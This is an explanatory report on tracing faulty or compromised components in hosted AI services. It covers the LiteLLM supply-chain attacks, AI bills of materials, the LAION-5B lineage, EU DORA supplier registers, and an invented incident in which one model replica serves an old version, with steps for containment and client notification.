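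In March, the official Docker image was safe because its dependencies had fixed versions. In October, the attackers replaced the image too. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), anyone who requested the tags "latest", "main-latest" or "main-stable" from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC received the malicious build. A bill that identified the image only as "litellm:main-stable" would have had the same entry before, during and after the attack. Including the image's digest would have let the operator distinguish the malicious build from the safe ones.

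A signature check would not have caught this release, because LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" it. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the attack to a key that the company accidentally published in May. LiteLLM removed the file containing the key but did not cancel the key. An attacker later used the key to obtain a token that gave control of all the company's code repositories.

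The build record for the Docker image gave the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real repository is "BerriAI/litellm". A person reading the record could easily have missed the extra hyphen, but a program that compared the recorded source with the expected one could have rejected the image.

After the March attack, PyPI recommended a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both sets of malicious releases, which were gone within hours. The setting also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to combine it with a tool that looks for known flaws and lets the fixes through.

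### Recording a model before, during and after a run

One way to keep a bill up to date is to write it while the system runs. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for trusted research environments, the secure systems in which researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records.

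Before a run, their software lists the installed packages. During the run, it records each package and model that the program loads, which can reveal dependencies that the first list missed. Afterwards, it computes a digest of the results and links that digest to the bill. The proposal adds fields to CycloneDX 1.5 for digests of the model and the container image, the source of the model's training data, and run settings such as numerical precision and chip type. The software also looks up each package in public databases of known flaws.

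A bill of this kind would connect a particular result to the model file and software that produced it, which an inventory made at release can't do. The proposal assumes a job with a beginning and an end, so it would have to be adapted for a shared service, where a server runs for weeks and answers millions of requests.

Radanliev and colleagues report 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity", 96.2% precision in matching packages to known flaws, and a 63% reduction in manual oversight. They obtained these figures in a simulated environment, with a cancer-prediction model based on decision trees. Language models are far larger and their results are much harder to reproduce, so the 98.7% figure may not apply to them.

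The proposal would not have stopped the March attack either. In the first hour, the public databases had no entry for the malicious versions. The recording programs are written in Python, so starting them in an environment with LiteLLM 1.82.8 would have set off the malware before they recorded anything. The record would still have been useful afterwards if the system had already copied it somewhere the malware couldn't reach.

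Bills also need protection against later editing. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a system that signs the bill during training. The bill includes digests of the model and records of its datasets and software environment. TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials), a British project, uses separate signed claims about the parts of an AI system. A developer can sign a claim that a model was trained on a certain dataset, and a security company can later sign another claim that the dataset has a flaw. The developer doesn't have to reissue the first claim, and readers can decide which signers to believe.

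This arrangement suits events like the LiteLLM attack, where people discovered that a version was compromised only after its release. But a developer can still sign a list that omits a dataset, whether by mistake or on purpose.

### LAION-5B and the links between organisations

Even an accurate bill of materials may not show everything that a bad component reached. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the history of AI artifacts as a graph, with an arrow from each dataset or model to anything made from it. They argue that current tools record only parts of this graph. A model can have several parents, as when a developer merges two models, and nobody can confirm a claimed parent by repeating the training. The steps also often take place in different organisations, which keep separate records. Cesarano and Monperrus think the existing frameworks for signed build records, SLSA and in-toto, can't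 represent such a history.

Their example is LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples that was used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it. By then, many developers had built other generators from models trained on the dataset, and nobody could list all of these generators.

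Bills of materials would have helped with only part of that search. A bill for Stable Diffusion could name LAION-5B, and a bill for a generator derived from Stable Diffusion could name that model as its parent, so someone could trace the generator back to the dataset. To start from the dataset and find the models derived from it, someone would have to collect the bills of every organisation involved and connect the entries, which works only if all of them identify the dataset and the models in the same way.

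One missing entry also hides everything further along the chain. If each developer records a model's parent 80% of the time, a search that follows three links will succeed only about 51% of the time (0.8³). Developers who keep their models private may not publish a bill of materials at all.

LiteLLM's dependents were much easier to find than LAION-5B's because PyPI publishes its packages' declared dependencies in one place. FutureSearch had counted 2,337 direct dependents by the day after the attack, although it did not trace the packages that depended on those. No comparable list existed for LAION-5B.

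## Tracing a substitution from one model service to its clients

Nobody publishes a list of the organisations that call a hosted model. The closest existing legal requirement comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has required financial firms in the European Union to keep a register of their technology suppliers since January 2025.

### The DORA register

About twenty kinds of firm, including banks, insurers and crypto-asset businesses, must keep the register, which records their contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out its form, a set of tables joined by four keys: the firm's reference number for the contract, an identification code for each firm and provider, a code for the business function that the service supports, and a code for the type of service.

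Suppose the insurer with the claims application buys access to a hosted model from a cloud company. Its register would contain, among other things:

| Subject | What the insurer records |
|---|---|
| Contract | Reference number, start and end dates, yearly cost |
| Provider | Legal name, identification code, country, ultimate parent company |
| Function | Claims handling, whether it is critical or important, and the target time for restoring it after a failure |
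| Subcontractors | Each company's code, its rank in the chain and the company it supplies |
| Replaceability | How hard the provider would be to replace, and whether the insurer has an exit plan and an alternative |

The cloud company has rank 1 because the insurer has a contract with it. A company that supplies the cloud company has rank 2, and so on down the chain. The insurer has to list outside subcontractors mainly for services that support critical or important functions, and then only the subcontractors whose disruption would harm the service's security or continuity.

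In a corporate group, the company that signs a contract may not be the one that uses the service, so the register records both. After a substitution, a warning sent to the signatory may never reach the office that uses the model.

### How supervisors combine the registers

Each register lists one firm's suppliers, but supervisors who collect many registers and group the entries by provider can see which firms depend on each provider. This works only if every firm identifies a provider in the same way, so the regulation requires standard company codes. The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (September 2025) corrected the instructions for the column in which firms state the type of code they used. Firms also give the code of the provider's ultimate parent, so supervisors can group subsidiaries of the same company.

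The European Supervisory Authorities, three EU bodies responsible for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, use the registers to designate critical providers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the first round. The authorities collected the register data and worked with national supervisors to assess each provider's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. They then notified the providers they considered critical and let them object before the final decision.

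The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains 19 companies. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the data suppliers Bloomberg and LSEG, telecoms companies such as Orange, and consultancies such as Accenture. No company on the list works mainly on AI. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, expects AI companies to meet the criteria for designation eventually, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* (December 2026).

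Designation gives supervisors a second source of information. Under rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), a critical provider reports its own subcontracting to the authority that oversees it, so supervisors can learn of links that the provider's clients have missed.

### Whether the register can identify a model version

The register has no field for a model, a version, an alias or a digest. The closest field is the type of service, for which firms choose one of 19 codes. A hosted model would probably come under cloud software or cloud platforms, along with email and databases. The dates are those of the contract. The insurer's register would therefore not change if the cloud company replaced the model.

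Many of the register's fields concern what happens if a service stops. They suit outages like the Google Cloud outage of October 2026, which Reuters reports affected several European firms for hours. They are less suited to a substitution, because the service keeps running. The register may also omit the model's developer, because a company that only publishes open weights doesn't supply a service to the host or its clients.

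Firms may add their own information, so the insurer could record the model's name and digest beside the contract. But these additions can take any format, which would make them hard for supervisors to combine, and the insurer would depend on the cloud company to report each change. The cloud company is the first to know which files its replicas have loaded, so it is the right party to keep a more detailed inventory.

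### Designing the host's inventory

Cesarano and Monperrus define traceability as the ability to list and verify everything that went into an artifact and everything that came from it. For a substitution, the host needs the second half, from the approved files to the people who received answers. The inventory can do this with six kinds of node:

| Node | What the host records about it | Its dated links |
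|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Digest of the manifest | Approved for an alias |
| Derived artifact | Its own digest and the conversion settings | Made from an artifact; approved for an alias |
| Replica | Identifier and pool (the group of replicas that share requests) | Loaded an artifact or derived artifact |
| Alias | The name that clients use | Pointed to an artifact or derived artifact |
| Client | Account number and a contact for incidents | Used an alias through a pool |
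| Client's customer | A reference that the client chooses | Received answers from the client |

Every link has a start time, an end time and a note of the evidence for it. When something changes, the host closes the old link and opens a new one. If the host overwrote the old link, an inventory that was correct on Thursday would not show Wednesday's mistake.

The approval links matter as much as the technical ones. Cesarano and Monperrus want the history of an AI system to include decisions such as test thresholds, because changing a threshold can change which version reaches users. If the inventory records each approval with its dates, a program can test whether a response came from approved files. Let *P*(*a*, *t*) be the set of digests approved for alias *a* at time *t*. A response *x*, requested under alias *a*ₓ and produced at time *t*ₓ from files with digest *d*ₓ, came from the wrong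 files if

*d*ₓ ∉ *P*(*a*ₓ, *t*ₓ).

An approved 8-bit copy passes this test because its own digest is in the set. An old version fails once its approval ends, even though the developer's signature is still valid.

### A record for every response

The links show which clients could have received a wrong answer. To find out which clients did, the host needs a record of each response. The response tags that Cesarano and Monperrus propose don't include the replica's identity, which a trace needs whenever one replica differs from the rest. A suitable record would contain a response number, the time, the client, the alias, the replica, the digest of the loaded files, and an identifier for the remaining configuration.

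The digest has to come from the files that the replica loaded. If the software copies it from the deployment settings, a replica with the wrong files will label all its answers with the expected digest. The host can compute the digest as it loads the files or take it from an attested setting, as Tinfoil's design would allow.

Even a correctly computed digest won't reveal a later change in GPU memory, or faults like those that affected Claude in 2025. But once engineers find a faulty server by other means, they can use the replica and configuration identifiers to look up every request it answered.

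The same records can help engineers locate a fault. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a system that searches documents before it answers. Over two weeks, its owners rebuild the document index, tighten a filter and edit the system prompt, and during that time its answers get worse. If the system tags each response with the versions that produced it, engineers can compare answers from before and after each change. Without the tags, they may notice the decline only when complaints accumulate, and then have three possible causes to investigate. Programs must be able to compare the tags, and the overhead of recording them must stay manageable at the service's full volume.

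The host should return the response number to the client with the answer. It doesn't have to disclose the replica's identifier, since the client only needs a number that the host can look up later.

### An invented case with forty clients

In this invented incident, a host's inventory lists 40 clients for one service. Contracts pin five of them to a separate pool. The other 35 share a pool of eight replicas, and the router chooses among the replicas at random. At 02:00, replica 6 restarts and loads the previous version of the model from an old folder. It computes and records the model's digest correctly, but nobody has configured it to stop when the digest isn't approved. At 05:00, a scheduled comparison finds the mismatch.

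The number of affected clients depends on which record the operator consults:

| Record | Clients | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| List of clients | 40 | They had access to the service that night |
| Dated links to pools | 35 | Their requests could have reached replica 6 |
| Response records | 9 | They received at least one answer from the wrong files |

A record of contracts like the DORA register could narrow the list only to 40 clients. The response records show that the shared pool answered 9,920 requests in the three hours. Replica 6 answered 1,240 of them, or one in eight, and those responses all went to nine clients. Of the other 26 clients in the pool, 21 sent nothing during those hours, and the other five sent eight requests in total, all of which happened to reach other replicas.

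Excluding the five pinned clients, which reduces the count from 40 to 35, assumes that the pinning worked. A pin is a routing rule, and routing rules can fail, as Anthropic's did in 2025. The operator should therefore confirm that none of the five appears in replica 6's response records.

To narrow the list from 35 clients to nine, the operator has to trust that the response records are complete. It can check this by comparing the number of records with a separate count, such as the one used for billing. If the host billed for 9,950 responses from the pool but has only 9,920 records, 30 responses have no record. The operator can't clear the clients that received those 30 until it finds out which replica produced them.

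### The reseller's sixty customers

One of the nine affected clients, a reseller with 60 customers, received 310 of the 1,240 affected answers. The host sees the reseller as a single account, so the host can't tell from its records which customers those answers reached. If the reseller passed each answer to one customer, anywhere from one to 60 customers could have been affected.

The host can't use probabilities to narrow the range, because it doesn't know how many requests each customer sent. The reseller may also store answers and reuse them when another customer asks the same question, so a customer could receive a wrong answer at noon, seven hours after the host found the fault.

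The reseller can identify the affected customers if it saved the host's response numbers. The host sends it the 310 numbers, and the reseller looks up which customers received those answers, including any answers it reused for other customers, and warns them. It can then tell the host how many customers it warned, say 14, without naming them.

Cesarano and Monperrus recommend a similar exchange for the history of models, in which organisations make signed claims about their dependencies and reveal as little else as possible. They expect that contracts or regulation may have to require this, since companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep such information private. From the start, the host's contract with the reseller should require the reseller to save response numbers. If the reseller hadn't saved them, it could only try to match answers by time and text after an incident, and the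 operator would have to treat all 60 customers as possibly affected.

The DORA register can also help clients identify incidents that may affect them. If one of the 60 customers is an EU bank that uses the service for a critical function, its register should list the reseller at rank 1 and the host at rank 2. The bank can then see that an incident at the host may affect it, even if the reseller doesn't notify it. It still can't tell whether its own answers came from replica 6.

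### The same night without replica logs

Suppose the host recorded every request but not which replica answered it. The deployment system still shows that replica 6 had the wrong files from 02:00 to 05:00. The router picked one of eight replicas at random for each request, so a client that sent *n* requests during that time received an expected *n*/8 answers from replica 6, and the probability that it received none is (7/8)ⁿ.

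| Requests sent | Chance of no wrong answers | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 51% | 0.6 |
| 20 | 7% | 2.5 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 6.3 |

A client with 20 requests was therefore very probably affected, but the operator can only estimate this. It also cannot identify the two or three answers that were wrong, so the client has to check all 20. Across the whole pool, clients would have to check 9,920 answers instead of 1,240.

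The host could still rule out the 21 clients that had sent no requests, but not the five that had sent eight requests between them. The chance that all eight missed replica 6 is (7/8)⁸, or 34%, so the operator would think it more likely than not that at least one of the five was affected, although the replica logs show that none was.

With sticky routing, a client that sent its 20 requests in one conversation would instead have a 7/8 chance of no wrong answers and a 1/8 chance of 20.

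### Containing the fault and keeping the evidence

The operator should first stop the router from sending new requests to replica 6. The other seven replicas then each handle about 14% more traffic, which a service with little spare capacity has to allow for. Conversations on replica 6 also need to move. If the wrong files might contain malicious code, the operator should also cut the replica's network access.

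Restarting the replica straight away would bring it back sooner but could destroy evidence. The old folder, the contents of memory and the local logs may show why it loaded the wrong files. The operator should copy these first, suspend the automatic deletion of response records, and put a copy of the records where the service's own accounts can't change them. It should also check the digests of the other replicas, in case any have loaded files from a similar folder.

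The operator then has to establish when the fault began. In this case, the restart record gives 02:00. If that record were missing and the last successful check had been at midnight, the operator would have to examine five hours of answers instead of three.

### Telling the clients

If the response records are ready to search, the operator may find the nine clients within minutes and can write to them directly. If the search will take hours, the operator should warn all 35 clients in the shared pool immediately, because some of them may be about to act on a wrong answer. The first warning can be short, as long as it makes clear that the trace isn't finished.

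The full notice should give each affected client:

- the start and end times, with the time zone, and the alias it called;
- the version that answered and what the host knows about how its answers differ;
- the numbers of the affected responses.

The host should tell the other 26 clients that it has checked and found no affected answers for them. If the end date later proves too early, as Anthropic's did in 2025, the host has to send a correction to everyone who got the original notice.

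EU financial firms can already demand much of this. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* lists the subjects that DORA requires their contracts with technology providers to cover, including incident notification, audits and subcontracting. A contract that only requires notice of "incidents" could leave it unclear whether a wrong model version counts, so firms should name substitution explicitly and ask for response numbers.

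The firms may also have to report to their own supervisors. National Law Review's *ESAs Publish First Report on Major ICT-Related Incidents Under DORA* explains that a major incident is one with a high adverse impact on the systems that support a firm's critical or important functions. An outage can easily meet this definition, but a substituted model may be harder to classify because the systems keep running and the harm comes from the model's answers.

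Firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025. About 29% of them, or roughly 980, began with failures at third-party providers, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. The main categories are broad, such as system failures and external events, so these figures can't show how many incidents involved a wrong model.

### Redoing the affected work

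The client has to do most of the repair, because it knows how it used the answers. The insurer can start with summaries that led it to reject a claim and finish with drafts that nobody sent. Its DORA register may help it set priorities, since the register already records which functions are critical and how quickly each must recover.

For each affected answer, the client resends the original request to a replica with the approved files. The new text will usually differ from the old even when nothing was wrong, so the client should compare what matters for its purpose, such as whether both summaries give the same date of injury. If somebody has already acted on the old answer, for example by refusing a payment, a person has to review the decision.

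If the client copied answers into a database or used them to label training data, it needs the response numbers stored with those copies and labels too. Without them, it may have to discard everything it added from that service during the three hours.

### Storage and privacy

Response records take up little space. At a generous 200 bytes each, records of ten million responses a day would total 730 gigabytes a year, less than one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model. Storing the requests and answers, at perhaps 4 kilobytes per exchange, would take about 15 terabytes a year. Tracing doesn't require the text, so the host can leave it with the client.

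In the invented case, replica logs reduce the number of answers to check from 9,920 to 1,240. If a person spends two minutes on each answer, this reduces the work from about 330 hours to about 41.

The records reveal something about clients even without the text. A sudden rise in a law firm's late-night requests might suggest that it is working on a large deal. Deleting records sooner reduces this risk but shortens the period that the operator can trace. Claude's routing error of 2025 lasted 42 days on Anthropic's own platform, so if records had been kept for 30 days, those from the first 12 days would have been missing when the fix was complete. Keeping records without text for several months is more sensible, with access limited to people investigating an incident.

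### Stale entries and attackers

An inventory that people update by hand soon becomes inaccurate. If 2% of entries go out of date each month and nobody corrects them, about 21% will be wrong after a year, or eight or nine of the 40 clients. DORA requires firms to review their registers regularly and correct errors promptly, but they may not find a mistake until long after an incident.

The host can generate most links automatically. The deployment system records what each replica loaded, and the router records which accounts called which alias. If an account appears in the traffic but not in the inventory, the host should add it immediately. It should be slower to remove inactive accounts, because some clients use a service only to prepare their annual financial statements. The host can't tell from traffic whether a client's emergency contact still works for that client, so it has to send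 a test message from time to time.

An attacker would also find the inventory useful for choosing a target, because it shows which service reaches the most clients, which clients share a pool, and which replicas still run an old version. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) warns that AI-enabled attack tools could target shared infrastructure and exploit single points of failure across many firms.

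The host can limit the damage from a breach by identifying clients only by account number in the technical records and keeping their names and contacts in a separate system. An intruder who copies only the technical records learns how the service works but not who uses it. Resellers can do the same for their customers, so the host never needs to hold those customers' names. But an engineer on duty at 05:00 has to match account numbers to contacts quickly to warn anyone, so the host needs an emergency procedure that grants access immediately and alerts a second person.

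An intruder who can edit the inventory is more dangerous than one who can only read it, because they could change the link that shows what replica 6 loaded and hide the substitution from everyone who relies on the trace. The host should send each new link and response record to an append-only copy, under credentials that neither the model servers nor their administrators hold.
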